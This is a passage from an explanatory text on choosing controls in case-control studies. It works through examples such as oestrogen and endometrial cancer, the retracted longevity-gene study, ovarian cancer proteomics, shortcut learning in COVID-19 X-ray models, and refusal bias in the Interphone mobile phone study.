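Feinstein (1988) later judged the reserpine reports, along with those on coffee and pancreatic cancer and on alcohol and breast cancer, against the standards of experimental research. In 1978, he and Horwitz had tried to bring case-control studies closer to those standards by proposing a new control group for studies of oestrogens and endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb.

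Earlier studies had found a strong association between oestrogen use and endometrial cancer. *Estrogens and endometrial cancer in a retirement community* (Mack, Pike and colleagues, 1976) compared all the cases in one community with controls from a roster of the women living there. The risk ratio for any oestrogen use was 8.0 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 18.1).

Horwitz and Feinstein suspected that detection bias had produced much of this association. Oestrogens can cause bleeding from the womb, and a woman who bleeds is likely to see a doctor, who may then find a small cancer that had caused no symptoms. Women who do not take oestrogens might have just as many of these cancers, but doctors would find fewer of them without bleeding to prompt an examination.

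*Alternative analytic methods for case-control studies of estrogens and endometrial cancer* (1978) proposed taking the controls from women who had undergone the same diagnostic procedure as the cases: dilatation and curettage, in which a doctor removes tissue from the lining of the womb. The odds ratio fell sharply with these controls.

Hutchison and Rothman (1978), in *Correcting a bias*, replied that the new controls had introduced another bias. Women who turn out not to have cancer often had the procedure because of bleeding, which oestrogens may have caused. A control group of these women will contain far more oestrogen users than the study base does. Wacholder and colleagues agree, and think that these women probably belong to the same secondary base as the cases but that their oestrogen use does not represent it.

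Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 women without cancer take oestrogens, and that oestrogens multiply the odds of endometrial cancer by five. Bleeding leads 20% of the users and 4% of the other women to have the procedure.

| | Take oestrogens | Do not take them | Odds of exposure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with endometrial cancer | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | |
| All women without cancer | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 | 5 |
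| Women without cancer who had the procedure | 400 | 320 | 1.25 | 1 |

The fivefold risk disappeared when the controls were women who had the procedure. These women look like better controls than women from the general population because they had bled, like many of the cases, and had gone through the same examination. But oestrogens helped to cause the bleeding, so by choosing women who had bled, the investigators also chose women who took oestrogens. This made the controls resemble the cases in oestrogen use, which the investigators wanted to compare.

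Controls who had the procedure would give the right answer only if oestrogens also made doctors five times as likely to find a cancer that was already there. That is unlikely, because endometrial cancer itself causes bleeding, which brings most women to a doctor sooner or later. Suppose that doctors find every cancer in women who take oestrogens and 80% of the cancers in other women. Controls from the general population would then give an odds ratio of 6.25 instead of the true 5. Controls who had the procedure would give 1.25, a much larger error than the one they were supposed to correct.

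The same reasoning limits how much detection bias could have contributed to Mack and colleagues' result. If oestrogens had no effect on risk, then even if doctors had found every cancer in the women who took them, they would have had to miss seven out of eight in the other women to produce a risk ratio of 8. To produce 3.5, the lower end of the confidence interval, they would have had to miss about 71%. Oestrogens could also bring diagnoses forward by a few months or years, which would add cases among new users for a time, but those cancers would then be missing from later years.

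The dispute therefore depended partly on how many endometrial cancers go undiagnosed. In *Necropsy diagnosis of endometrial cancer and detection-bias in case/control studies*, Horwitz, Feinstein and colleagues (1981) used examinations after death, which can reveal cancers that nobody found in life. Undiagnosed cancers alone do not establish their argument, which also requires that oestrogens lead doctors to find enough of these cancers to account for the association. *An analysis of detection bias and proposed corrections* (Greenland and Neutra, 1981) examined both the bias and the remedies.

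Hulka, Grimson and colleagues (1980) tried alternative control groups in another study of oestrogens and endometrial cancer. Wacholder and colleagues cite it, along with the 1978 study, as an example of control groups that gave conflicting results. Investigators then have to decide which group's results to trust, and here that depends on why women had the procedure. Doctors now accept that oestrogen taken on its own after the menopause causes endometrial cancer.

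Kopec and Esdaile raise the same objection to drawing both lung cancer cases and their controls from a file of chest X-rays, because smoking may also have contributed to the controls' lung diseases. If investigators are worried that exposure affects detection, they can instead define cases as only serious disease with obvious symptoms, which doctors are likely to find whether or not the patient was exposed.

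### Magnetic fields and families who moved

Even a practical rule about addresses can exclude people from one group but not the other. Savitz, Wachtel and colleagues (1988) studied children under 15 in the Denver area in *Case-control study of childhood cancer and exposure to 60-Hz magnetic fields*. All 356 children diagnosed with cancer between 1976 and 1983 were eligible as cases. They found controls by random telephone dialling. The investigators measured the magnetic fields in the children's homes and classified the power lines outside with "wire codes", a rough guide to long-term exposure.

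Homes whose wire codes indicated stronger fields were more common among the cases, with an odds ratio of 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.3). The association was weaker for measured fields, with an odds ratio of 1.4 (0.6 to 2.9) when household appliances were using little power and 1.0 when they were using a lot.

Wacholder and colleagues point out that the investigators excluded potential controls who had moved between the diagnosis of a case and the selection of its matching control, but placed no similar restriction on the cases. The investigators were right to exclude families that had arrived in Denver after the diagnosis. But the rule also excluded families that had moved from one Denver home to another, even though they had been in the study base all along. The controls therefore came only from families that had stayed in the same home during that interval.

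This would distort the result if families that moved were more likely to live near heavy power lines, perhaps because more of them rented. Suppose half the families moved during the interval, and 20% of those who stayed and 30% of those who moved had lived in homes with high wire codes. Then 25% of the whole base would have lived in such homes, but only 20% of the controls, so the odds ratio would be 1.33 even if magnetic fields were harmless. It would reach 1.5 if about 35% of the families that moved had lived in such homes. *Selection bias from differential residential mobility* (Jones, Shih and colleagues, 1993) proposed this kind of bias as an explanation for the association between wire codes and childhood cancer in several studies.

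The Denver investigators could have avoided the problem by also dropping cases whose families had moved during the same interval, which would have left a smaller study of settled families. Alternatively, they could have kept the controls who had moved within the area and classified the power lines outside the homes where those children lived when the matched case was diagnosed.

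## Cases and controls measured or processed differently

The Denver investigators applied a rule about house moves to the controls but not to the cases. Investigators can also choose both groups correctly but measure exposure more accurately in one than in the other. The comparable accuracy principle of Wacholder and colleagues requires equal accuracy in both groups, unless the analysis can correct for the difference.

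### Why equal errors are preferable

An example from Wacholder and colleagues, with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, seems to contradict this principle. The measurement makes equal errors in both groups. It records 80% of exposed people as exposed (80% sensitivity) and 80% of unexposed people as unexposed (80% specificity). These errors reduce the odds ratio from 6 to 2.7.

| Errors in measuring exposure | Cases recorded as exposed | Controls recorded as exposed | Odds ratio |
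|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 400 | 6.00 |
| In cases only | 680 | 400 | 3.19 |
| In both groups | 680 | 440 | 2.70 |

Measuring the controls accurately gives an estimate of 3.19, which is closer to the truth. But the exposure in this example does raise the risk. If it had no effect, unequal measurement errors between cases and controls could create a false association.

Suppose 5% of both cases and controls are exposed, and a faulty measurement correctly identifies 80% of exposed people but also records 20% of unexposed people as exposed. It would record 23% of either group as exposed. If investigators use it for the cases and measure the controls accurately, the odds ratio is 5.7. If they do the reverse, the odds ratio is 0.18, and the exposure appears protective. Using the faulty measurement for both groups gives the correct odds ratio of 1.

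If *p* is the true share of a group that is exposed, the recorded share is

(1 − specificity) + *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When sensitivity and specificity are the same for cases and controls, and the same share of each group was truly exposed, the recorded shares will also be equal, apart from chance. If sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%, the group with more exposure will also have more recorded exposure. Equal errors in a yes-or-no exposure can therefore weaken an association, but apart from chance they cannot create or reverse one. Wacholder and colleagues caution that equal accuracy does not always move a result towards no association, although they think a reversal is unlikely. The effect of unequal errors is usually unpredictable.

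Investigators can sometimes correct for differences in measurement error between cases and controls by measuring some people both ways. If the information on cases came from one clinic and the information on controls from another, investigators can compare the two clinics' records for patients who attended both. This works only if attending both clinics is unrelated to the answers patients give.

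### Memory, timing and a group's own collection process

Interviews can produce unequal errors if patients search their memories harder than healthy people do, or deny a habit that might make them responsible for their illness. In 1992 Wacholder and colleagues found little research on the question, but most of the recent studies suggested that such differences did not seriously distort results. They warned that choosing sick controls to avoid a recall problem that may not exist can do more harm if the controls' disease is related to the exposure.

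Questions also have to refer to the same period of life for cases and controls. If investigators ask a man diagnosed with cancer at 60 about his diet five years earlier, they should ask an age-matched control about his diet at 55, even if the control is 63 when they interview him. In workplace studies, instruments for measuring dust or fumes may improve over time, so investigators may need to compare cases and controls from the same years.

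Measuring cases and controls with unequal accuracy is a different problem from drawing controls from the wrong study base, because measuring everyone again by a single method would remove the unequal accuracy but not the selection bias.

Selection and measurement faults often occur together. When investigators take controls from a different source than the cases, different staff have usually measured those controls with different equipment, often in different years. Any difference in how the data were collected then becomes a difference between cases and controls.

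### Genes and extreme old age

In July 2010, Paola Sebastiani, Thomas Perls and colleagues at Boston University reported in *Science* that 150 genetic variants could identify people likely to live to about 100. They ran a genome-wide association study, which compares hundreds of thousands of variants between cases and controls. The cases were 801 people aged 95 to 119 from the New England Centenarian Study, and most of the 926 controls came from a database run by Illumina, a company that makes chips for reading DNA. A model based on the 150 variants correctly classified 77% of a separate group of cases and controls.

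Other geneticists immediately doubted the result. *Critics cast doubt on recent longevity gene study findings* (Edwards, 2010) reported that the laboratory had switched to a different chip, the 610-Quad, when the original went off the market. About 10% of the centenarians had been typed on the new chip. Kári Stefánsson, the founder of deCODE Genetics, knew that the 610-Quad tended to miss the common form of two variants and report only the rare form. These were two of the variants the study linked most strongly to long life.

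*Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans* (Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues, 2012), a corrected version of the study, gives the number of people genotyped on each chip.

| | 610-Quad | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| New England centenarians | 102 | 759 |
| Second group of very old people | 44 | 209 |
| The study's own controls | 4 | 237 |
| Database controls for the first comparison | 0 | 673 |
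| Database controls for the second comparison | 0 | 341 |

The 102 people include 39 whom the laboratory genotyped after the original paper appeared. Excluding those 39, about 8% of the New England centenarians were genotyped on the 610-Quad, compared with fewer than 1% of their controls.

Suppose 1% of people carry the rare form of a variant that has no effect on lifespan, and the chip reports the rare form in everyone typed on it. If 64 of 800 centenarians and 4 of 900 controls are typed on that chip, the study will find the rare form in about 71 centenarians and 13 controls, an odds ratio of almost 7. If 8% of each group had been typed on it, the odds ratio would be 1.

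Stefánsson used the same reasoning in reverse. Before he knew the true figure, he estimated from the published frequencies of the two variants that about 8% of the centenarians had been typed on the 610-Quad. This is good evidence that the chip produced those two associations. He also believed that similar faults explained most of the other reported associations, but that is harder to establish from two variants.

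The original paper seemed to confirm its findings in the second group of very old people. But 17% of that group had been typed on the 610-Quad and none of its controls had, so the same error would have appeared again. The geneticist Daniel MacArthur pointed out this weakness in *Serious flaws revealed in "longevity genes" study* (Genetic Future, 2010). Sebastiani replied that a third laboratory had retyped control samples and found the same associations. The investigators had also repeated the analysis with 867 controls from a study of Parkinson's disease. Both checks changed only the control data, so neither could detect an error in the centenarians' readings.

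MacArthur saw another warning sign in the paper's supplementary data. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a real association usually appears in several nearby variants. The strongest associations in this study appeared in isolated variants, as they would if the chip had misread those variants.

For the corrected version, the researchers compared readings from the 610-Quad and the older chip for 32 people typed on both. Of 294,153 variants, 915 (0.3%) had different readings on the two chips in at least two people. That error rate is low, but a genome-wide study ranks its variants by strength of association, so a few badly misread variants can reach the top of the list.

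The researchers retracted the *Science* paper in July 2011. Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011) quotes the journal's statement that there was no misconduct. The researchers still believed their main findings. After peer review, however, *Science* decided that a paper based on the corrected data would not meet its standards, which include a reliable replication sample.

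The corrected model used 281 variants. In the second group of very old people, it correctly identified 60% of the cases and 58% of the controls, where guessing would get 50% of each right. It did better among the oldest people, correctly identifying 78% of another 60 centenarians, whose median age was 107. Only one variant, near a gene already linked to lifespan, passed the usual significance threshold for a genome-wide study. Some genetic signal therefore remained, but the model lost most of the accuracy that had made the first paper remarkable.

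The database controls also raised a study-base problem. They came from more ethnic groups than the centenarians did, and when the researchers first drew controls at random, associations appeared too strong across the whole genome. Choosing controls with ancestry similar to the centenarians' removed this excess. It could not correct for differences between the chips, because two people with the same ancestry can still have their DNA read by different chips.

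### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in the blood could be used to detect ovarian cancer. They used mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by their ratio of mass to electric charge and records the signal strength at thousands of values of that ratio. A computer program derived the pattern by comparing samples from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. In a further set of samples, it correctly classified all 50 women with cancer and 63 of the 66 without.

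Doctors had no good screening test for ovarian cancer. Companies soon announced plans to sell one based on this approach (Ransohoff, 2005, *Bias as a threat to the validity of cancer molecular-marker research*). They intended to introduce it by early 2004, but doubts about its reliability delayed it (*Lessons from controversy*, 2005).

The research programme had put its raw data online, along with two later sets of measurements. Keith Baggerly and two other statisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center analysed all three datasets. They concluded in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (2004) that much of the apparent pattern could have come from how laboratories processed the samples rather than from cancer.

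Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) report in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that, in the newest of the three data sets, signals at just two values, 2.79 and 245.2, perfectly separated the women with cancer from the others. Both values are in a range where this kind of machine gives unstable readings. The signal at 2.79 was also very weak, and that value is far below the mass of a single amino acid. They used such values as a negative test. If cancer and control samples differ where nobody expects useful information, someone has probably processed them differently.

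The original researchers replied that small molecules might contain real information about cancer, and that they had mixed cancer and control samples at random. But by December 2004 they had stated on their website that they had not randomised these samples.

Another research group had found 18 values that separated cancers from controls in one data set and, in an apparent replication, separated them perfectly in the next. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values chosen at random worked almost as well in the second data set. They also found that, for 13 of the original 18 values, the signal was higher in women with cancer in one set and higher in healthy women in the other. If the signal came from a protein that cancer produces, the difference should have been in the same direction in both sets.

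A later experiment with a more precise machine had a clearer fault. The laboratory ran all the control samples before any of the cancer samples, and the machine broke down during the later runs. One signal was high in the healthy women and in the first half of the cancer patients but not in the second half, so it evidently depended on when the laboratory ran each sample.

The researchers replied that they had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise that experiment, but the problem remains. When every control is run before every case, any gradual change in the machine affects the two groups differently, and no analysis of the same data can separate that difference from an effect of cancer. Random ordering would have spread the errors across both groups. The reanalysis shows that these measurements were not good evidence of a sign of early ovarian cancer in blood, but it does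 not rule out that one exists.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained computer models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Few hospitals had shared images of patients with COVID-19, so developers often took positive images from new public collections and negative images from pre-pandemic archives. A model could then classify images correctly by recognising which collection they came from. A safety classifier can do the same when its harmful and benign examples come from different sources.

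DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on data assembled in this way. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50% for guessing. A model could score above 99% on unseen images from the same collections, but the score fell below 80% on images from other hospitals. They found that the models relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

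Some developers also chose controls from an obviously different population. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Several studies had used X-rays of children aged one to five as controls, while their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could do well by telling children from adults.

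These models are now mainly of historical interest, but newer research has found similar problems. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. The same ranking score was 85% at first but fell to 62% when the researchers compared infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms and other characteristics. Much of the apparent accuracy came from recruitment, because the infected volunteers were more likely to have symptoms.

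In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The models scored 63% for beans and 73% for beer. A knee joint is unlikely to reveal either habit directly, but the images also contain information about the patient, the clinic and the X-ray machine.

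### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

Even when investigators process cases and controls identically, a diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if they compare patients who have obvious disease with healthy volunteers. Doctors need a test mainly for people between these extremes, such as patients with early disease or with another illness that causes similar symptoms.

In an invented example, a blood test is positive in 90% of women with advanced cancer, 50% of women with early cancer, 20% of women with a benign disease of the same organ, and 2% of healthy women. In the clinic, half the cancers are early, and half the women without cancer have the benign disease.

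| People tested | Positive, with cancer | Positive, without cancer | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cases and healthy volunteers | 90% | 2% | 441 |
| Patients in the clinic | 70% | 11% | 19 |

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds ratio of a case-control study, with a positive test in place of the exposure. Both rows use the same test and laboratory and differ only in the choice of people.

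Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured this effect in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. They compared studies of the same tests within 18 meta-analyses. Studies that recruited patients and controls separately had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that tested a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If a test's true sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, this increase would make both appear to be about 87%.

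Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated this analysis with 31 meta-analyses covering 487 studies. The diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with either Lijmer's result or no inflation. The evidence of inflation was firmer for studies that collected data retrospectively, where the ratio was 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2).

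The average inflation is much smaller than in the invented example, and it will vary from test to test. The studies compared may also have differed in other ways, but the comparisons still support the expectation that recruiting cases and controls separately makes tests look better than they are.

### Collecting specimens before the outcome

Pepe, Feng and colleagues (2008) proposed a remedy in *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification or prediction*. Investigators enrol people from the population in which doctors would use the test, and collect and store their specimens before anyone knows who has or will develop the disease. Once the outcomes are known, they choose cases and controls at random from the people enrolled. The laboratory tests the specimens without knowing which came from cases.

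To evaluate a test for women with a suspicious ovarian mass, for example, investigators would take blood from every eligible woman before surgery. Women later found to have cancer become the cases, and the controls come from those found to have benign masses. All of them reached the hospital by the same route. Staff could not have handled the blood differently according to the diagnosis, because nobody knew it yet.

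This approach addresses both the choice of controls and the handling of specimens. It resembles a case-control study within a cohort, which Wacholder and colleagues regard as a model of the study-base principle because investigators know exactly who is in the base.

Early collection is expensive when the disease is rare. If 4 in 10,000 women develop ovarian cancer each year, researchers would have to follow 125,000 women for a year to obtain 50 cases. They would test only those 50 specimens and a few hundred from controls, but would have to store the rest. Researchers can therefore start with separately recruited groups to find out whether a marker is worth studying, provided they do not treat the resulting accuracy as an estimate of the test's accuracy in practice.

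Specimens stored early can still be treated unequally later. If a laboratory tests the cases as they are diagnosed and the controls several years afterwards, the controls' blood will have spent longer in the freezer and the equipment may have changed. The laboratory has to test cases and controls together, in random order, using specimens stored for similar lengths of time.

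## Checking a control group and estimating the remaining bias

Even when investigators recruit and test controls carefully, the exposure may be more or less common among the controls than in the study base. Investigators can seldom observe the whole base, so they look for signs of a difference and then estimate how much it could have changed the odds ratio.

### Checks on the controls

Investigators can start by comparing the controls with outside figures for the study base. In the invented town, a third of the 600 controls took the pill. Suppose pharmacy records showed that only 30% of the town's women did. The exposure odds would be 0.43 in the base and 0.5 among the controls, which would make the odds ratio 14% too low. But the 95% confidence interval for the controls' share runs from about 30% to 37%, so the investigators could not tell whether a gap this size came from bias or chance.

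The outside figure also has to measure the same thing as the figure from the controls. A list of mobile phone subscribers, for example, doesn't reliably show who uses a phone. Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues (2011) point out in *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* that such lists left out company subscriptions and that the named subscriber was not always the user.

Investigators can also test an exposure that should have no effect on the outcome. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, although it is not a control in the sense used here. For example, the sex chromosomes determine a person's sex, so variants on other chromosomes should be about equally common in men and women. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes research on two large genetic datasets, UK Biobank and that of the testing company 23andMe. Variants linked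 to more education tended to be more common in women in 23andMe and in men in UK Biobank. Biology is unlikely to produce opposite patterns in the two datasets, so different kinds of men and women probably joined each one.

A test exposure is useful only if the suspected selection fault would change how common it is among the controls. If a telephone survey misses poor women, eye colour among the controls will probably match the source population even though pill use does not.

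Investigators can also repeat the analysis with only the cases and controls who share a list or an area, as the Izhevsk investigators did with the voter list. They can do the same with interview dates. In *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use*, the INTERPHONE Study Group (2010) interviewed controls an average of three months after their matched cases, while phone use was rising quickly. Using only pairs interviewed within a month of each other hardly changed the odds ratio for regular phone use. The delay is therefore unlikely to have caused serious error, but this check does not test for other differences between the groups.

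Finally, investigators can ask people who refuse to take part a few questions about the exposure. In a Finnish study of phones and brain tumours, *Selection bias due to differential participation* (2005), 777 controls and 726 cases gave full interviews, and another 321 controls and 103 cases gave only brief ones by telephone. *Mobile phone use and risk of acoustic neuroma* reports that, in Finland and Sweden, people who gave only brief answers used phones somewhat less. Most non-participants did not answer even the brief questions, and their phone use may have differed from that of both groups.

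### Whether to recruit a second control group

Some researchers recommend a second control group as another check. Wacholder and colleagues agree that consistent results are reassuring, but they point out that if the results conflict, investigators have to decide which is correct and in effect discard the other. They conclude that "doubt is not a good basis for choosing an additional control group" and usually advise choosing the better group at the design stage. They make an exception for groups that serve different purposes, such as controlling for different confounders.

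Dantas, Ximenes and colleagues (2007) came to a more favourable view in *Selection bias*, a Brazilian study of whether a second dose of BCG, a vaccine against tuberculosis, gave schoolchildren extra protection. The cases were young people in Recife with newly diagnosed tuberculosis. The first controls were people of similar age attending the health units that the cases had used for routine care. When the results differed from those of a randomised trial of the same vaccine, the investigators recruited a second control group from the cases' neighbourhoods.

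The vaccine usually leaves a scar, so the investigators counted scars to find out who had received a second dose. They calculated the vaccine's efficacy as 1 minus the adjusted odds ratio.

| | One scar | Two scars | Odds of a second dose | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 75 | 94 | 1.25 | |
| Health unit controls | 180 | 371 | 2.06 | 39% (2% to 62%) |
| Neighbourhood controls | 213 | 264 | 1.24 | 8% (−77% to 52%) |

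The neighbourhood estimate agreed with the trial. All 61 health units offered the second dose, so frequent visitors had more chances to receive it. Dantas and colleagues warn against recruiting controls from people attending an institution that delivers the intervention under study. A sample of everyone registered at the units might have been less distorted, because it would not over-represent frequent visitors.

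The confidence intervals for efficacy overlap widely, so those two estimates alone do not show that the control groups differed. Comparing the groups directly gives stronger evidence, as the odds of having had a second dose were 1.81 times as high among the health unit controls as among the neighbours (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 2.40). The investigators recruited the neighbours about two years later, but the available vaccination cards showed no BCG doses during those two years.

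Dantas and colleagues conclude that two control groups can be valuable when investigators are unsure which one represents the study base. But their study had a randomised trial to settle the disagreement between the groups, and most studies do not. Without the trial, they could still have suspected that the health unit controls were biased, because they knew where people received the vaccine. A second group is most useful when investigators can say in advance how each group might be biased.

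Two control groups may agree because they share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is sound. If people with the exposure are less willing to be interviewed, they will be underrepresented in both a neighbourhood sample and a telephone sample. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar warning about separate studies.

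### Correcting the odds ratio

If investigators have measured the factor that distorted selection, they can treat it as a confounder. In the hernia example, the control group contained too many men, and comparing cases and controls of the same sex removed the error.

This works only if the measured factor explains the difference in selection. In Recife, the investigators adjusted the comparison between the two control groups for sex, contact with tuberculosis, employment, income and several household possessions. The odds ratio stayed between 1.77 and 1.87 whichever factor they adjusted for. None of these factors measured how often a person visited the health unit.

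If investigators can estimate how exposure affected participation, they can instead divide the odds ratio by the bias factor, *ad*/*bc*. Suppose they invite 1,000 people to be controls, and 400 of them are exposed. Of those invited, 60% of the exposed and 80% of the unexposed take part. Participation among the cases does not depend on exposure.

| | Exposed | Unexposed | Odds of exposure | Odds ratio |
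|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 140 | 200 | 0.70 | |
| Controls who took part | 240 | 480 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Everyone invited as a control | 400 | 600 | 0.67 | 1.05 |

The investigators see only the first two rows. The bias factor is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and dividing the estimate of 1.40 by it gives 1.05. They should also divide the confidence limits by this factor, which changes the interval from 1.07–1.83 to 0.80–1.37. The exposure appeared harmful before the correction, but the corrected interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

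The new interval is too narrow because it treats the participation rates as exact. If the true rates were 65% and 75%, the corrected odds ratio would be 1.21. If exposure had reduced participation among the cases by the same proportion as among the controls, the original odds ratio of 1.40 would have been right. Investigators should therefore report results for a range of plausible rates.

*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* graphs such a range for the association between smoking and having a proctoscopic examination (an inspection of the rectum). The odds ratio was 0.76 among people who agreed to have their insurance records linked and 0.69 in the full data. The graph shows which participation patterns could have reversed the association, so readers can judge whether any of them is realistic.

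### Bounds for unknown selection

Investigators often do not know how participation varied with exposure. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) gives a formula for the largest error that an unmeasured factor could cause. Investigators do not need the selection probabilities to use it, but they have to judge how strongly the factor could be related to the disease and to selection.

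One of their examples is a Brazilian case-control study of Zika virus in pregnancy and microcephaly, a condition in which a baby has an unusually small head. The odds ratio was 73.1, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 13.0 and no upper limit. The study included live births and stillbirths but not pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Poor access to medical care might have made an abortion less likely and microcephaly more likely.

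The formula uses two ratios for infected women and two for uninfected women. In each group, *r* is the largest ratio between the risks of microcephaly at different levels of access to care. For infected women, *s* is how many times as common poor access was in the pregnancies the study could include as in those it missed. For uninfected women, *s* is how many times as common good access was in the missed pregnancies as in the others. Each group contributes

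*r* × *s* / (*r* + *s* − 1),

and the product of the two results is the largest possible bias. If either ratio in a group is 1, that group contributes a factor of 1, because a factor must be related to both disease and selection to cause this bias.

Smith and VanderWeele suppose that *r* is 2 in both groups and that *s* is 1.7 for infected women and 1.5 for uninfected women. The bias could then be at most 1.26 × 1.20, or 1.51. Dividing 73.1 by this gives 48.4, which is the lowest value compatible with those assumptions rather than a best estimate.

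They also calculate how large all four ratios would have to be, if they were equal, to explain away an association completely:

√OR + √(OR − √OR).

In the Zika study, it would take four ratios of 16.6 to explain the observed odds ratio, and four of 6.7 to bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to 1. Smith and VanderWeele consider it unlikely that all four are that large. The invented odds ratio of 1.40 is much easier to explain by selection bias, because four ratios of 1.65 could be enough.

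The method assumes that the chosen factor accounts for every link between selection and disease among people with the same exposure. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* notes that it works only for yes-or-no outcomes and that estimating the factor's effects can be difficult or subjective. *SelectionBias* (2023), which describes software for calculating these bounds and tighter ones, notes that the ratios are especially hard to specify when several things affect selection. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to studies that also have unmeasured confounding and measurement error.

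### Refusals in the Interphone study

The Interphone study provides real figures for people who refused to take part. Investigators in 13 countries compared people aged 30 to 59 who had glioma or meningioma, the two most common types of brain tumour, with matched controls. They defined a regular phone user as someone who had made at least one call a week for six months.

| | Meningioma | Glioma | Controls |
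|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 78% | 64% | 53% |
| Refused | 11% | 11% | 30% |
| Odds ratio for regular use (95% confidence interval) | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.94) | |

Regular phone users appeared to have about 20% less risk of either tumour. The investigators thought real protection implausible and looked for an error.

Most centres had asked people who refused the full interview to complete a short questionnaire instead. *Quantifying the impact of selection bias caused by nonparticipation* (2009) reports that 56% of the controls who completed the questionnaire were regular phone users, compared with 69% of those who gave a full interview. Among the cases, the figures were 50% and 66%. In both groups, people who refused the interview used phones less, but many more controls than cases refused, so relying on the people interviewed overestimated phone use more for controls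 than for cases.

We can estimate the bias roughly by assuming that everyone who refused resembled those who answered the questionnaire, and by ignoring people who were too ill or impossible to contact. Adding the refusers lowers the exposure odds from 2.23 to 1.80 among the controls and from 1.94 to 1.75 among the glioma patients. The bias factor is then (1.94/1.75) × (1.80/2.23), or about 0.90. The published estimates range from 0.87 to 0.92 in the most plausible scenarios.

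Dividing by 0.90 raises the odds ratio from 0.81 to 0.90 for glioma and from 0.79 to 0.88 for meningioma. Both confidence intervals would then just include 1. Refusal therefore explains perhaps half of the apparent protection, and chance could explain the rest.

Early symptoms are another possible cause. Swerdlow and colleagues suggest that headaches or impaired thinking may have kept some people with undiagnosed tumours from starting to use a phone, and note that the risk of glioma looked lowest among the newest users. The INTERPHONE Study Group had already argued against this kind of explanation because most users had started two to ten years before diagnosis, when early symptoms were unlikely to matter.

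More recent figures suggest both explanations may be partly right. In *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk*, Bouaoun, Byrnes and colleagues (2024) estimated participation by when people began using a phone. Their figures imply a bias factor of about 0.83 for people who started between 1993 and 1997, but 0.97 for those who started in 2001 or later. Refusal could therefore have lowered the odds ratio noticeably for established users but hardly at all for the newest ones, whose low odds ratio is more plausibly due to early symptoms. These estimates are uncertain because only 26% of nonparticipating controls and 9% of nonparticipating cases answered the questionnaire.

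*A case–control study of risk of leukaemia* found no apparent protective effect of phone use. It recruited relatives by marriage and other non-blood relatives as controls, and 75% took part. The invitation described a study of leukaemia and modern life, not of phones. The investigators think this may have prevented the bias seen in the brain tumour studies. But leukaemia is less likely than a brain tumour to affect someone's ability to use a phone, which could also explain the result.

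Correcting for refusal alone can also mislead. Among the tenth of Interphone's regular users who reported the most hours on the phone, the odds ratio for glioma was 1.40 (1.03 to 1.89). Dividing it by 0.90 to correct for refusal would raise it to 1.56 and make heavy use look more dangerous. But some cases reported implausible amounts of phone use, and Bouaoun and colleagues found in simulations that reporting errors like those in Interphone could produce an odds ratio of 1.91 for the heaviest users even if phones had no effect. They could not model refusal and reporting errors together because the short questionnaire had not asked how much people used their phones.

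### What to report

Readers can make such calculations only if investigators publish the necessary figures. The usual standard is STROBE, a 22-item checklist explained in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007). Under STROBE, investigators running a case-control study should describe the source population and explain how and why they chose the cases and controls. They should report the number of people at each stage, from eligibility to analysis, and why others did not take part. They should also discuss the likely direction and size of any bias.

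Researchers who follow the checklist report many of these details separately for cases and controls. In Interphone, a single participation rate for the whole study would have hidden that controls refused almost three times as often as cases. Estimating the bias required both the separate rates and the questionnaire on phone use among people who refused.

STROBE covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one, so investigators can complete every item and still have chosen the wrong controls. A complete report at least gives readers the information they need to notice the mistake.

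## Harmful and benign examples from different sources

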